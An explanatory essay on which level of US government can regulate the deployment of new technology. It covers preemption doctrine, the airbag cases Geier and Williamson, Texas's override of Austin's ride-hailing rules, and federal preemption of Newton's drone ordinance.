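# Which level of government should control the deployment of autonomous AI systems

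## How power is divided between cities, states and the federal government

In the United States, cities, states and the federal government all regulate technology that operates in public, and their powers overlap. Over roughly the past fifteen years, they have fought over ride-hailing, drones and self-driving vehicles, and more recently over state laws on artificial intelligence. Most of these disputes concern deployment, which means putting a finished system to work among the public rather than designing, training or testing it. The same issue arises with AI agents, which are software built on an AI model that acts for a user, such as by sending email or making purchases, with little step-by-step direction.

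Suppose a company is ready to launch a fleet of robotaxis (passenger vehicles for hire that operate without a human driver aboard). Federal officials say the decision is theirs because the federal government regulates vehicle design. State officials say it is theirs because states license drivers, and the car is acting as the driver. The mayor says the cars will stop in the city's bus lanes and get in the way of its fire engines. Each has a plausible claim. The company needs to know which of these governments is a veto point, meaning a body whose refusal is enough to stop a deployment in the area it governs.

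### Who outranks whom

The Supremacy Clause, in Article VI of the Constitution, makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to follow it. Preemption occurs when a higher government's law displaces a lower government's law. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) describes it as ubiquitous in modern regulation, including banking, medicines, air transport and car safety. Where Congress and its agencies have not acted, there is no federal law to displace state law, and states keep their general authority to govern for public health, safety and welfare, which courts call the police power.

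Cities are in a weaker position. The Constitution does not mention them, and a city holds only the power that its state gives it. The broadest grant of this sort is home rule, the power a state grants its cities to make their own laws, which the state can usually take back. (Usually, because a few state constitutions, including those of California and Colorado, reserve some purely local affairs to cities. Even there, state law prevails on matters of statewide concern.)

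Both the federal government and the state can override a city ordinance. A company challenging an ordinance under federal law has to find a federal statute or rule that displaces it, but a state legislature can usually override the ordinance simply by passing a law that withdraws the city's authority over the subject.

Federal statutes that preserve state law generally preserve city law too. In *Wisconsin Public Intervenor v. Mortier* (1991), the Supreme Court let local pesticide ordinances stand under a federal act that preserved regulation by a "State", reasoning that local governments are "convenient agencies" through which states exercise their powers. It reached the same result in 2002 for the tow-truck safety rules of Columbus, Ohio. These decisions help a city defend its rules against challenges under federal law but not against its own state, because the power they protect is the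 state's power to delegate.

### Express, field and conflict preemption

Express preemption occurs when a federal statute explicitly displaces state law. *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026) is a recent example. John Durnell had used the weedkiller Roundup for about twenty years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma. A Missouri jury awarded him more than $1 million because the label carried no cancer warning. But the federal pesticide act bars states from imposing labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones, and the Environmental Protection Agency had approved the label without such a warning. The Supreme Court held 7–2 that the act displaced Durnell's claim.

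The local ordinances had survived in 1991 under this same act. The outcome in each case depended on what the ordinance or claim tried to control, because the act makes labels uniform across the country but lets states regulate the sale and use of the product. To tell which state laws a federal statute preempts, one therefore has to look at which activities its preemption clause names.

An express preemption clause can override state and local laws without replacing them. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) gives the example of Portland, Oregon, which restricts private companies' use of facial recognition in places open to the public. In 2025 Congress considered a provision that would have stopped states and cities from enforcing laws of this kind for ten years, even if no federal rule covered the same subject. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

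Field preemption occurs when a higher government's law occupies an entire subject. Lower governments may not add their own rules, even ones that agree with the higher law. The Supreme Court has found field preemption in nuclear safety, aircraft noise, locomotive equipment and the registration of foreign nationals. In 2012 it held that federal law displaced an Arizona statute that merely made violating a federal registration requirement a state crime as well.

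Even where federal law occupies a field, a state can have some room to refuse. California once barred new nuclear plants until a state agency found that there was adequate storage and disposal for spent fuel. Two utilities objected that only the federal government could regulate nuclear matters. In 1983 the Supreme Court upheld the California law because the state had acted out of concern for electricity supply and the economics of the plants, and had not tried to regulate radiation safety. As the Congressional Research Service recounts, the Court has since narrowed this inquiry into motives. In a 2019 case about Virginia's ban on uranium mining, most of the justices declined to examine the state's reasons because mining on private land lay outside the federal regulator's jurisdiction. Where motives still count, a state that fears an accident may do better in court if it defends its law on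 economic grounds instead.

Under conflict preemption, federal law displaces a state law that cannot work alongside it. Sometimes this is because nobody could obey both. In the Supreme Court's example, federal law forbids the sale of avocados with more than 7 percent oil, and a state forbids the sale of those with less than 8 percent. No seller could comply with both laws, so the state's would give way. In a 2013 case on generic drugs, the Court rejected the argument that a seller could comply with both laws by not selling the product, because that reasoning would leave this kind of preemption with almost no meaning.

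More often, a company could obey both laws, but a challenger argues that the state law interferes with what Congress or a federal agency was trying to achieve. Lawyers call this obstacle preemption. It is much less predictable, because a court has to decide what the federal purpose was and how much interference is too much. The Supreme Court has sometimes presumed that Congress did not mean to displace the states' traditional powers, but according to the Congressional Research Service, it has applied that presumption inconsistently. Congress cannot remove the uncertainty just by writing an express preemption clause, because courts may still find an implied conflict that the clause does not cover.

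### Airbags and seat belts

Two Supreme Court cases about car equipment show how fine the judgment can be. Both concerned Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 208, the federal rule on protecting occupants in a crash, and both began as tort suits, in which an injured person or a bereaved family sues for damages. A damages award counts as lower-level law for this purpose because it rests on a legal duty. If a jury can make a manufacturer pay for leaving out an airbag, local law in effect requires the airbag.

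The Supreme Court's *Geier v. American Honda Motor Co* (2000) arose from a 1992 crash in which Alexis Geier was seriously injured when her 1987 Honda Accord hit a tree. She was wearing her seat belt, but the car had no airbag. She and her parents sued under District of Columbia law, arguing that Honda should have fitted one. The version of Standard 208 then in force required manufacturers to put passive restraints in only 10 percent of the cars they built after September 1, 1986, rising in stages to 100 percent of cars built after September 1, 1989. Passive restraints are devices, such as airbags or automatic belts, that protect occupants without any action on their part, and manufacturers could choose which to install.

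The outcome then depended on whether the 10 percent was a floor, meaning a minimum that lower governments may exceed, or a ceiling, meaning a standard they may not exceed. The District's courts could demand airbags in 100 percent of similar cars if it was a floor, but not if it was a ceiling.

The Supreme Court decided, by five votes to four, that the standard was more than a minimum. The majority relied on the standard's history. In the early 1970s the Department of Transportation had let manufacturers fit ignition interlocks, which prevented a car from starting until its occupants buckled up. The public hated them, and in 1974 Congress barred the department from requiring them. When the department returned to passive restraints in 1984, it feared a similar backlash against airbags, which would add about $320 to the average price of a car, cost about $800 to replace, and could injure children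 who were sitting out of position. It therefore wanted a mix of devices and a gradual start, so that manufacturers could improve the technology and everyone could learn which devices worked. A legal duty to put airbags in every car would have defeated both aims. The government's lawyers made this argument to the Court, and the majority gave their view some weight.

The opposing argument had some force. The standard set no upper limit on airbags and counted a car with an airbag as 1.5 cars toward the manufacturer's quota, so the agency did not seem worried about having too many. The majority replied that the credit helped achieve a mix of restraints, because the real danger was too few airbags. Manufacturers had planned to meet an earlier version of the rule almost entirely with cheaper automatic belts.

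Eleven years later, the Supreme Court decided *Williamson v. Mazda Motor of America, Inc.* (2011). The case arose from a 2002 crash in which another vehicle struck the Williamson family's 1993 Mazda minivan head on. Two family members wearing lap-and-shoulder belts survived, but Thanh Williamson, who was in a rear aisle seat with only a lap belt, died. The 1989 version of Standard 208 let manufacturers install either kind of belt in that seat. The family sued in California, arguing that Mazda should have installed a lap-and-shoulder belt. The California courts relied on *Geier* to dismiss the case, reasoning that the lawsuit would take away a choice that a federal rule had given the manufacturer.

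The Supreme Court reversed them without a dissent. The department's reason for leaving the choice open was different this time. In 1984 it had wanted variety for the sake of safety. In 1989 it believed that lap-and-shoulder belts were safer, expected no public resistance to them and had no interest in a mix. It had declined to require them in rear aisle and middle seats mainly because it thought they would cost too much there for the benefit. Many federal safety rules, perhaps most, involve a similar judgment about cost. The Court reasoned that if such a judgment were enough to block a lawsuit, nearly every federal minimum would become a maximum. The government's lawyers also told the Court this time that the suit could go ahead. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote separately to correct the lower courts that had read *Geier* too broadly. She explained that a choice between options blocks a state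 claim only if the agency needed manufacturers to have that choice to reach its goal.

Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the result but thought the reasoning indefensible. The text of Standard 208 offered a choice in both cases, and in his view they differed only in the majority's "psychoanalysis" of the regulators. He would have relied on the plain words of the statute, under which complying with a federal standard does not exempt anyone from liability at common law (the judge-made law behind most tort claims).

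The criticism has some merit. A company cannot tell from the regulation alone whether states may impose stricter requirements. It also has to read the explanation the agency gave when it issued the rule, and then guess what the government will tell a court years later. An agency can partly protect manufacturers from stricter state duties, or leave them exposed, through how it explains its rule.

### The vehicle and the driver

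The statute behind both cases is the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966. It is the basis for federal regulation of vehicle design, while states have traditionally regulated vehicle operation. Its preemption clause, now section 30103(b) of title 49 of the United States Code, covers both states and any "political subdivision of a State", which includes cities. When a federal safety standard is in effect, they may have their own standard for the same aspect of a vehicle's performance only if it is identical to the federal one.

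A federal vehicle standard therefore sets both the minimum and the maximum that state legislatures and regulators can require. A state that wants better brakes than the federal standard requires cannot order manufacturers to build them. Juries have more freedom because of section 30103(e), the provision on which Justice Thomas relied. In *Geier*, the Supreme Court read it as keeping tort suits outside the express preemption clause but still subject to ordinary conflict preemption, which is why the plaintiffs in both cases had to argue about federal purposes. The express clause displaces state rules only where a federal standard already covers the same aspect of performance, which leaves a gap that matters for new technology.

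*Advisory Nonpreemption* (Light, 2017) describes how states regulate the driver through licensing, insurance and tort law. Their authority to do this comes from the police power, not from the 1966 act. Congress left that authority with the states, so it could also take much of it away. Cities can set parking rules, issue taxi permits and control the curb where their states allow it.

At the federal level, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets vehicle standards and oversees recalls. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the standards and can sell them without the agency's prior approval, and the agency acts afterward if something is wrong. Under the traditional division, the robotaxi company from the opening example would have to meet NHTSA's standards for brakes and steering and get the state's permission to operate. The mayor's objection would matter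 only as far as state law allowed. Self-driving software complicates this division because it is part of the vehicle and also does the driver's work.

### Which level ought to decide

Having the authority to decide doesn't mean a government would decide well. The standard economic case for local control comes from Wallace Oates's *Fiscal Federalism* (1972), which proposes assigning each decision to the lowest level of government whose territory contains all the people who bear its costs and enjoy its benefits. Places differ in what they need and want, and a local government can fit its policy to the place, whereas a central one tends to set a single policy for everybody.

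A small invented example shows the logic. Suppose that the ideal number of robotaxis is 2 per 10,000 residents in a hilly, snowy city and 10 in a flat, dry one of the same size, and that the harm from missing the ideal equals the square of the gap. The best single rule for both cities is 6. It misses by 4 in each, so the harm is 16 + 16 = 32. If each city sets its own number, the harm is zero. In general, if place *i* has the ideal level *qᵢ* and the average of these ideals is *q̄*, the best uniform rule does harm equal to

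Σ (*qᵢ* − *q̄*)²

which is larger the more the places differ, and zero if they all want the same thing. Differences of this kind are easy to imagine for self-driving cars. Light observes that if such cars cannot drive safely in snow or heavy rain, they might do very well in Nevada and badly in Maine.

The result depends on four conditions. The effects of each city's choice must stay inside the city. Running two policies must cost no more than running one. The central government must be unable to set a different number for each city, either because it lacks local knowledge or for political reasons, since otherwise decentralizing would gain nothing. And city officials must choose what is best for their residents. That last condition is a strong assumption in any city where an established taxi trade has influence over the council, though lobbyists also work on state legislatures and Congress.

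The two standard arguments against decentralization each challenge one of these conditions. One is about spillovers, the harms and benefits that cross a boundary. Suppose the snowy city's limit does 40 units of harm to people outside it, such as commuters whose ride has to end at the city line, and the uniform rule of 6 would prevent all of that harm. Local choice then does 40 units of harm and the uniform rule does 32, so the uniform rule is better even though it suits neither city. Mismatched rules can also cause spillovers. Light notes that once self-driving cars regularly cross state lines, differences between the states' rules could cause accidents.

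The other argument is about economies of scale. A manufacturer that has to design, test and certify a separate version of its car for each state repeats those costs for each version and passes them on to its customers. In the example, the cities are better off sharing one rule if a second set of rules adds more than 32 to costs. The auto industry has long argued for national standards for this reason.

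Both arguments are far stronger for some rules than for others, which gives the old division between design and operation an economic basis as well as a legal one. A car has the same brakes in every state, so fifty brake standards would be costly without giving any one state's residents special protection. A rule that keeps cars off one street during school hours mostly affects people on and around that street, and it is cheap to follow for a company that can reroute its fleet from a central computer. The hard cases are local rules on operation that a company can satisfy only by redesigning its product, and local refusals that mostly burden people who live elsewhere.

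## Ride-hailing in Austin: the state replaces the city's rules

In most states, city governments license taxis. In the early 2010s, Uber and Lyft began offering a similar service, using an app to match passengers with people driving their own cars. Within about five years, most states had restricted their cities' power to regulate the new service. In Austin, Texas, the companies lost a public vote over the city's rules, left, and returned a year later under a state law that voided those rules.

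### The ordinance and the vote

Ride-hailing companies launched in Austin in the first half of 2014 without the city's permission. That October, the city council passed a temporary ordinance that let them operate legally with few restrictions (The Texas Tribune, 2015). Council member Ann Kitchen then led an effort to write permanent rules. Austin already required taxi, limousine and bus drivers to give fingerprints for a criminal background check, and she wanted the same rule for ride-hailing drivers. Kitchen told her colleagues that the police had received seven complaints of sexual assault by ride-hailing drivers between April and August 2015.

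The council adopted the rule on December 17, 2015, by nine votes to two. According to a law firm's note on JD Supra, prospective drivers would give their fingerprints to the city's transportation department. State officials would check the prints against Texas criminal records, and the FBI would check them against national records. The city would then decide who could drive. The companies wanted to keep using private screening firms, which search for records by name, Social Security number and past addresses. They argued that fingerprinting would add cost and delay without making anyone safer.

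A political committee funded by Uber and Lyft drafted a rival ordinance and submitted 65,103 signatures for it, according to Austin Monitor. That was more than enough to make the council either adopt the proposal or put it to a public vote, and it went on the ballot as Proposition 1. *Uber State Interference* (Borkholder, Montgomery and colleagues, 2018), a critical report from two labor advocacy groups, says the companies spent $8.6 million on the campaign, about $200 for each vote they won. The measure failed on May 7, 2016, by 56 percent to 44. Austin Monitor's *Prop 1 ride-hailing measure is soundly defeated* (2016) put turnout at about 17 percent.

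Two days later, Uber and Lyft chose to stop service rather than comply with the city's rules, even though Uber was complying with a fingerprint rule in Houston (The Texas Tribune, 2016).

Smaller companies took their place. A city memo listed eight of them in January 2017, according to a local newspaper (Community Impact, 2017). The city had seen 450,000 ride-hailing trips in November, about 29 percent more than in July. The ordinance phased in the fingerprint requirement. The benchmark then in force required fingerprinted drivers to provide 85 percent of service, by hours or by miles, and all eight companies had passed it. So ride-hailing could operate under the city's rule, though service from the two large companies might have been cheaper or more convenient.

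### What the state law changed

Austin had home rule, but the state could override its ordinance with an ordinary bill. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 100* passed the House on April 20, 2017, by 110 votes to 35, and the Senate on May 17, by 21 to 9. It took effect on May 29, and Uber and Lyft resumed service in Austin that day. The law makes the regulation of ride-hailing "an exclusive power and function of this state" and voids every city ordinance on the subject.

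The table compares it with the city's ordinance and with Proposition 1. The proposition's text appears in Austin City Council's *Ordinance No. 20160217-001* (2016), which called the election.

| | Austin's ordinance (2015) | The companies' Proposition 1 (2016) | HB 100 (2017) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing body | City | City | Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation |
| Background check | Fingerprints, checked against state and FBI records | Check by a screening firm the city approves; no fingerprints | Search of commercial databases and the national sex offender website, arranged by the company |
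| Disqualifying convictions | Same as Proposition 1 | Violence, theft or fraud at any time; drunk driving within seven years | Violence, theft, fraud or drunk driving within seven years; anyone on the sex offender website |
| Fees | Annual city fees, including 1 percent of local revenue for a fund to help drivers comply | 1 percent of local revenue to the city | State permit fee only |
| Data for the city | Monthly reports | Quarterly reports | Whatever the company agrees to share |
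| Limit on drivers' hours | 12 in any 24 | 12 in any 24 | None |

HB 100 gave the companies more than they had asked Austin's voters for. Under Proposition 1, the city would still have licensed them, collected 1 percent of their local revenue, received their data and limited their drivers' hours. After HB 100, it could do none of this. The state also relaxed the standard for drivers. Proposition 1 would have barred someone convicted of assault eight years ago from driving, but state law bars that person only if they are listed on the sex offender website.

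Fees were also much lower under the state's rules. A fiscal estimate carried by LegiPlex (2017), a bill-tracking service, assumed that 13 companies would each pay the state $5,000 a year, or $65,000 in all. Austin alone had collected more than $500,000 in under five months. Cities kept their ordinary traffic rules, as long as these treated ride-hailing drivers like everyone else, and airports could still charge fees and set some conditions.

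### Why most states did the same

The Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2017) records the sponsors' complaint about a "confusing patchwork" of local rules. Texas A&M Transportation Institute's *State vs. Local Control at the Center of Legislative Debates* (2017) counts 20 Texas cities with ordinances that the bill would override. The sponsors' complaint is the argument from economies of scale, and it is stronger for drivers than for the companies. A part-time driver picking up passengers in both Austin and San Antonio might need a permit for each city, while Uber already ran software that changed its prices by neighborhood within minutes. The institute found no clear evidence that local rules had slowed the industry's growth.

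Texas could have solved the drivers' problem without removing the cities' powers, for instance by making every city accept permits from any other. The House Research Organization's *Texas may consider how transportation network companies are regulated* (2017) describes a 2015 bill that would have partly done this by setting statewide standards while letting cities require a check against the state's fingerprint database, but it died in committee.

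Counts of the states that, like Texas, overrode local ride-hailing rules vary with the date and the definition. The House Research Organization counted 31 in November 2016. By August 2017, according to Mobility Lab, a transportation research group, 33 states explicitly preempted local rules and seven more did so in part. In January 2018, Borkholder and colleagues counted 41, including states whose laws limited local power only by implication or only on some subjects.

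Uber led the lobbying for these laws, along with Lyft. Borkholder and colleagues found that Uber had 370 lobbyists in 44 states in 2016, and that the two companies had more lobbyists than Amazon, Microsoft and Walmart combined. In Texas, Uber hired 26 lobbyists for the 2017 session and spent between $820,000 and $1.6 million. Emails the researchers obtained show that Uber wrote or co-wrote the first drafts of bills in Ohio and Oregon. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that writes bills for state legislators to copy, had circulated a model ride-hailing bill in 2014. Borkholder and colleagues oppose preemption, but their findings rest largely on public records. Some Democrats also supported HB 100, including 12 of its 74 sponsors.

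States could also classify drivers as independent contractors, which cities could not do because employment status depends mostly on state and federal law. HB 100 treats drivers as contractors if the company meets a few conditions, such as not setting their hours. Borkholder and colleagues counted 25 states that had adopted a presumption or an outright rule that drivers are not employees. This may partly explain why the companies preferred state laws, since employees are entitled to benefits and protections that contractors lack.

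California reached a similar result in 2013 without a new statute. Its cities regulate taxis, but its Public Utilities Commission regulates charter vehicles, which passengers book in advance. That September, the commission put app-based rides in the charter category. It required the companies to get a state license, carry insurance, inspect cars and run criminal checks on drivers, but not to fingerprint them. Los Angeles could still fingerprint its taxi drivers, but only the state regulated Uber drivers. The governor appoints the commission's members, so no city council or legislature had to vote on the change. The commission later gained authority over robotaxi passenger service.

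### Why New York City kept its power

New York City's Taxi and Limousine Commission, a city agency created in 1971, still regulates ride-hailing there. It requires drivers to pass a fingerprint check, and the Texas A&M Transportation Institute has noted that Uber and Lyft comply. In 2018 the city went much further than Austin ever had when it stopped issuing most new ride-hailing vehicle licenses and set a minimum rate of pay for drivers.

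This was partly because the city had rules in place before the companies came. The commission already licensed cars that passengers booked by telephone, and Uber entered the market in 2011 with licensed cars and drivers, so it was harder to argue that the state needed to fill a gap in the rules. In Austin, the companies started without permission, and the council then had to write rules for a service that people already used.

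State law also protected New York City's power to write its own rules. When New York State legalized ride-hailing outside the city in 2017, it exempted cities of more than a million people, and only New York City is that large. Other local governments lost the power to write their own rules, although counties and larger cities could prohibit pickups altogether. Uber spent $1.8 million on lobbying in the state in the first half of that year, more than any other group, according to Borkholder and colleagues.

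There was also a practical case for a local regulator. The consultant Bruce Schaller, cited by the Texas A&M Transportation Institute, argues that cities where many people hail cabs on the street tend to get too many drivers and more overcharging, and need an agency close enough to enforce the rules. New York is the country's largest market of this kind, and its size probably gave it bargaining power as well, because leaving New York would have cost the companies far more than leaving Austin. Even so, Mayor Bill de Blasio backed down from his 2015 proposal to cap ride-hailing vehicles after Uber campaigned against it.

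### Whether Austin's rule made passengers safer

A fingerprint check establishes who someone is better than a check based on names, which can fail when an applicant lies. *Ridesharing and Taxi Safety* (2024), by the Government Accountability Office, which conducts investigations for Congress, reports that the FBI's fingerprint matching is more than 99.6 percent accurate. In a lawsuit described in the Los Angeles Times' *Prosecutors* (2015), California prosecutors alleged that a man who had served 26 years for second-degree murder applied to Uber under another name. The company's check found no criminal history, and he gave 1,168 rides. According to the Houston Press, Houston officials described a driver whom a private screening firm had cleared even though he had 24 aliases and an outstanding arrest warrant.

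But fingerprint records have gaps of their own. They often show an arrest without showing whether it led to a conviction, and they miss people whom the police cited without taking prints. GAO noted that name searches are usually faster and can find some of these missing records. The gaps also raise a question of fairness. In many cities the police arrest Black and Hispanic people at higher rates, so a system that rejects people over unresolved arrests would exclude more of them. (Austin's supporters replied that an arrest alone did not necessarily disqualify anyone and that applicants could appeal.)

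Uber produced some evidence against Austin's existing system. It checked 163 drivers who held city chauffeur permits, and 53 failed, according to Route Fifty's *Uber vs. Austin* (2015). This could mean that the city had missed their records, or only that Uber applied a stricter standard. A city may also know about a driver's record and license the driver anyway, as Houston did with hundreds of taxi drivers who had convictions, according to the local television station ABC13.

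Austin's own results are hard to interpret for the same reason. By mid-December 2016 the city had barred 197 people because of what their checks revealed, and by late January it had fingerprinted 8,343 drivers. Those barred were a little over 2 percent of applicants if the two groups do not overlap. The memo does not show whether passengers were any safer, or how many of the 197 would have passed a commercial check, which is needed to compare the two methods. GAO cited a 2016 National Academies report that found no empirical studies of whether either kind of check protects passengers.

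Austin had too few ride-hailing trips for a study of assaults to easily detect an effect of fingerprinting. GAO reports that in 2019 Uber received 2,826 reports of the five most serious types of sexual assault, against drivers as well as passengers. Uber provided about 1.4 billion trips in the United States that year, or roughly one report for every 500,000 trips. At Austin's volume of 450,000 trips a month, the same rate would produce about 11 reports a year. If fingerprinting had prevented half of them, the difference would be five or six reports, which could easily be chance.

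Less serious incidents are far more common. In August 2025 *The New York Times* reported, using sealed court records, that Uber had received 400,181 reports of sexual assault or sexual misconduct in the United States between 2017 and 2022. Uber replied that about three-quarters of them concerned less serious conduct, such as comments about someone's appearance. The problem was still larger than the company's published figures on serious assaults had suggested. The total does not show which background check works better, because it does not compare drivers by the kind of check they passed.

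The companies' supporters argued instead that ride-hailing improves safety by keeping drunk people from driving. The House Research Organization cited a Temple University study, which found that Uber's cheapest service reduced motor vehicle homicides in California by up to 5 percent a quarter. National studies have since produced conflicting results on ride-hailing's effect on total road deaths.

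*The Cost of Convenience* (John Barrios, Yael Hochberg and Hanyi Yi, 2020) compared changes in fatal crashes in American cities that had ride-hailing with changes in those that did not have it yet, and found that its arrival raised deaths by about 3 percent. The paper also found more driving and congestion, which would help explain the increase. *Uber and Alcohol-Related Traffic Fatalities* (Michael Anderson and Lucas Davis, 2021) used Uber's own monthly data on rides in each census tract, an area of a few thousand people, and estimated that ride-hailing had reduced alcohol-related deaths by 6.1 percent and all traffic deaths by 4 percent.

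The difference in data may explain much of the conflict. Anderson and Davis showed that Uber's availability explains less than 3 percent of the variation in ride-hailing use between tracts. When they used Uber's entry dates instead of its ride data, their results became inconsistent and statistically insignificant. The ride data are better suited to detecting an effect, which is a reason to give their finding more weight. The finding is still not decisive, because ride-hailing use also tends to grow in places that are changing in other ways that affect crashes.

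Neither study tests a fingerprint rule. They are relevant to Austin only because the companies left, and other services replaced many of the lost rides. Robert Hampshire and colleagues surveyed 1,840 former Uber and Lyft users in the city and asked how they now made the kind of trip they had last taken with those companies. About 42 percent had switched to another ride-hailing service and 45 percent to a personal vehicle. If Anderson and Davis are right, some of those who switched to a personal vehicle may have been driving home drunk, and that harm would have to be weighed against any assaults the fingerprint rule prevented.

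## Drones over Newton: a federal court strikes down a city's rules

Texas overrode Austin's ride-hailing rules. When a city regulates drones, the federal government is more likely than the state to override its rules, because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft and airspace nationwide. Yet small drones fly low enough for people on the ground to hear them, and their cameras can see into gardens. The Boston suburb of Newton, Massachusetts, adopted its own drone rules in 2016, and a federal court struck down the four that one resident challenged.

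### Who controls the air above a house

In *United States v. Causby* (1946), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the old common-law doctrine that whoever owned land also owned all the air above it, because the doctrine would have exposed every transcontinental flight to countless trespass suits. But the Court still left landowners some of the air above their land.

The Causbys raised chickens on 2.8 acres near an airport outside Greensboro, North Carolina. Starting in 1942, landing military planes crossed the property at 83 feet, 18 feet above the tallest tree. About 150 frightened chickens died flying into walls, and the family gave up the business. The Court held that the government had in effect taken a right of way over the farm and owed compensation. It reasoned that landowners must control the "immediate reaches" of the air above their land, or they could not put up buildings or plant trees.

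The Court declined to say how high those reaches extend. The public's right of passage began at the minimum safe altitude, which federal rules then set at 300 to 1,000 feet, depending on the aircraft, the terrain and the time of day. That left the status of the air between the treetops and that altitude unsettled. Justice Hugo Black, dissenting, thought that Congress should adjust landowners' rights as aviation grew, and that the Court had made this harder.

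Small drones fly almost entirely in this unsettled band because the FAA generally keeps them below 400 feet. *Causby* was about compensation, so it does not settle who may regulate them there. But the Court checked its result against North Carolina's property law, and states still largely define trespass, which gives them a stake in the answer. According to the American Bar Association's *Clearing the Air*, courts in later decades treated an overflight as a trespass only if the aircraft entered the immediate reaches of the land and substantially interfered with the owner's use of it. A single drone passing at 200 feet would probably not meet that test.

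### Newton's four rules

Newton's city council began discussing drones in August 2015, mainly to protect residents' privacy. The ordinance it passed in December 2016 covered drones weighing less than 55 pounds and set a $50 fine after one warning. Michael Singer, whom Rupprecht Law describes as a medical doctor and Harvard professor, lived in Newton, owned several drones and held an FAA certificate to fly them. He sued the city, and Judge William Young of the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts decided the case, *Singer v. City of Newton*, in 2017.

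Singer's broadest argument was that federal law occupied the whole field, so cities could not regulate drones at all. Congress had told the FAA in 2012 to plan for bringing drones safely into the national airspace, and the agency had since issued detailed rules for small drones, known as Part 107. But the FAA had written when it issued them that state or local governments might best handle some matters, such as privacy. Judge Young concluded that the agency expected some local regulation, and he rejected Singer's argument. He also rejected Newton's claim that the FAA had allowed cities to regulate alongside it. Each local rule would survive only if it did not conflict with federal law.

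Judge Young began with Newton's requirement that every drone owner register with the city clerk. Under the FAA's guidance at the time, no state or local government could add its own registration requirement without the agency's approval, which Newton did not have. The city argued that it was filling a gap in the federal system, because a federal appeals court had recently ruled that the FAA could not make hobbyists register model aircraft. Judge Young answered that Newton was trying to register all drones, at any altitude, and not just those model aircraft. The guidance was not a formal rule, but he deferred to it as the FAA's interpretation of its own regulations.

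Under two of the other rules, pilots needed a private landowner's express consent to fly over the property below 400 feet, and the city's consent to fly over city property at any height. Because the FAA generally required small drones to stay below 400 feet, nobody could fly one anywhere in Newton without a landowner's consent. Judge Young called the combination "an essential ban on drone use" and held that it thwarted Congress's plan to integrate drones into the airspace. The rule on city property would have failed on its own, because it had no upper limit and so applied in airspace that was plainly open to federal air traffic.

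Newton's ban on flying beyond the operator's sight was nearly identical to the federal rule. The FAA let a designated observer watch the drone instead and could waive the requirement, but Newton's ordinance lacked both exceptions. On this ban, Judge Young relied on decisions that treat aviation safety as an exclusively federal subject. In one, from 1989, the appeals court for his region struck down Rhode Island's drug-testing requirement for airline pilots.

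This reasoning is in slight tension with the judge's refusal to find that federal law occupied the field. The two are consistent if federal law occupies the field of aviation safety but not every subject that involves a drone, a position the FAA later took.

The decision left Newton with some authority. The unchallenged parts of the ordinance stayed in force, including a ban on using drones for surveillance, and Judge Young noted that the city could redraft the rest. He did not decide how close to the ground federal airspace extends, according to the Daily Journal's *Local drone law preempted in first of its kind ruling*. Newton appealed but then dropped the case, according to Rupprecht Law, so no higher court reviewed Young's reasoning, and judges elsewhere are free to disagree with it.

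### What the FAA leaves to states and cities

The FAA currently claims exclusive authority over aviation safety and the efficient use of airspace at every altitude, according to its *State and Local Regulation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Fact Sheet* (2023). It says states and cities may regulate drones for other reasons, as long as their rules do not conflict with FAA regulations or impair drones' reasonable use of airspace.

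| Subject | Probably within state or local power | Probably preempted |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Take-off and landing sites; zoning; where the operator may stand | Flight routes, altitude limits set for safety, a ban over a whole city |
| Privacy | Laws on voyeurism and harassment; limits at low altitude over schools or parks | A citywide ban, even one meant to protect privacy |
| Property | Limits on flights in the immediate reaches that substantially interfere with the owner's use | Selling or leasing air rights for drones above roads |
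| Police | Warrant requirements for drone surveillance; limits on facial recognition | Enforcing the FAA's own rules as state or local law |
| Drones and pilots | Registration that is purely administrative | Pilot licenses, safety training, required safety equipment |

The entry on registration is a change from the guidance Judge Young relied on. Newton might now be able to defend a simple list of drone owners, although a court would still ask whether the city was using it to control flights.

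The 2023 guidance is stricter in another respect. The FAA noted that some readers had taken its earlier version to mean that federal law occupied no part of drone regulation, and it rejected that reading. It also ruled out "co-regulation" of safety and airspace with the states. But the guidance is only the agency's opinion about the law, and a court can disagree with it.

A city's most useful power over a drone delivery company is control over take-off and landing sites. Delivery drones need a place to load and charge, and a city can use zoning to keep a hub away from houses. But the company can build its hub in the next town and fly over the city anyway. The next town may then collect taxes from the hub while the city's residents hear the drones.

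Commercial operators also have a legal defense that hobbyists lack. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 preempts state and local laws that relate to the prices, routes or services of air carriers. The FAA applies the act to drone companies with federal authority to provide interstate transportation. Such a company could argue that a zoning rule excluding drone hubs from an entire city significantly affected its service, even if the city's only concern was noise.

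The FAA also regulates aircraft noise at its source, so a city probably cannot require quieter propellers, but it can complain to the FAA. In 2024, after residents of College Station, Texas, objected to the noise from Amazon's drones, the mayor wrote to the agency to oppose the company's plan for more flights there, because the city did not regulate the flights itself.

### A Texas law that survived

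Texas has restricted drones more successfully than Newton did. State law makes it a crime to photograph people or private property from a drone with intent to conduct surveillance. It also bans drone flights below 400 feet over prisons, large sports venues and critical infrastructure such as refineries and power plants. A journalist and two press organizations challenged both provisions and argued that federal law preempted the flight bans.

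They won in the trial court on free speech and vagueness but lost on appeal. In *National Press Photographers Association v. McCraw* (2024), which replaced an October 2023 opinion, the Fifth Circuit also rejected the preemption claim. The court noted that the FAA had considered putting a preemption clause in its 2016 rules for small drones and decided against it. It also quoted the agency's 2023 guidance, which listed low-altitude security restrictions over some infrastructure as an example of what states may probably do.

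The outcomes in Massachusetts and Texas differed partly because the laws did. Newton's rules covered all land in the city, while the Texas bans cover only particular kinds of site. Texas also exempts commercial operators who follow FAA rules, except over prisons, so its law does little to obstruct delivery companies.

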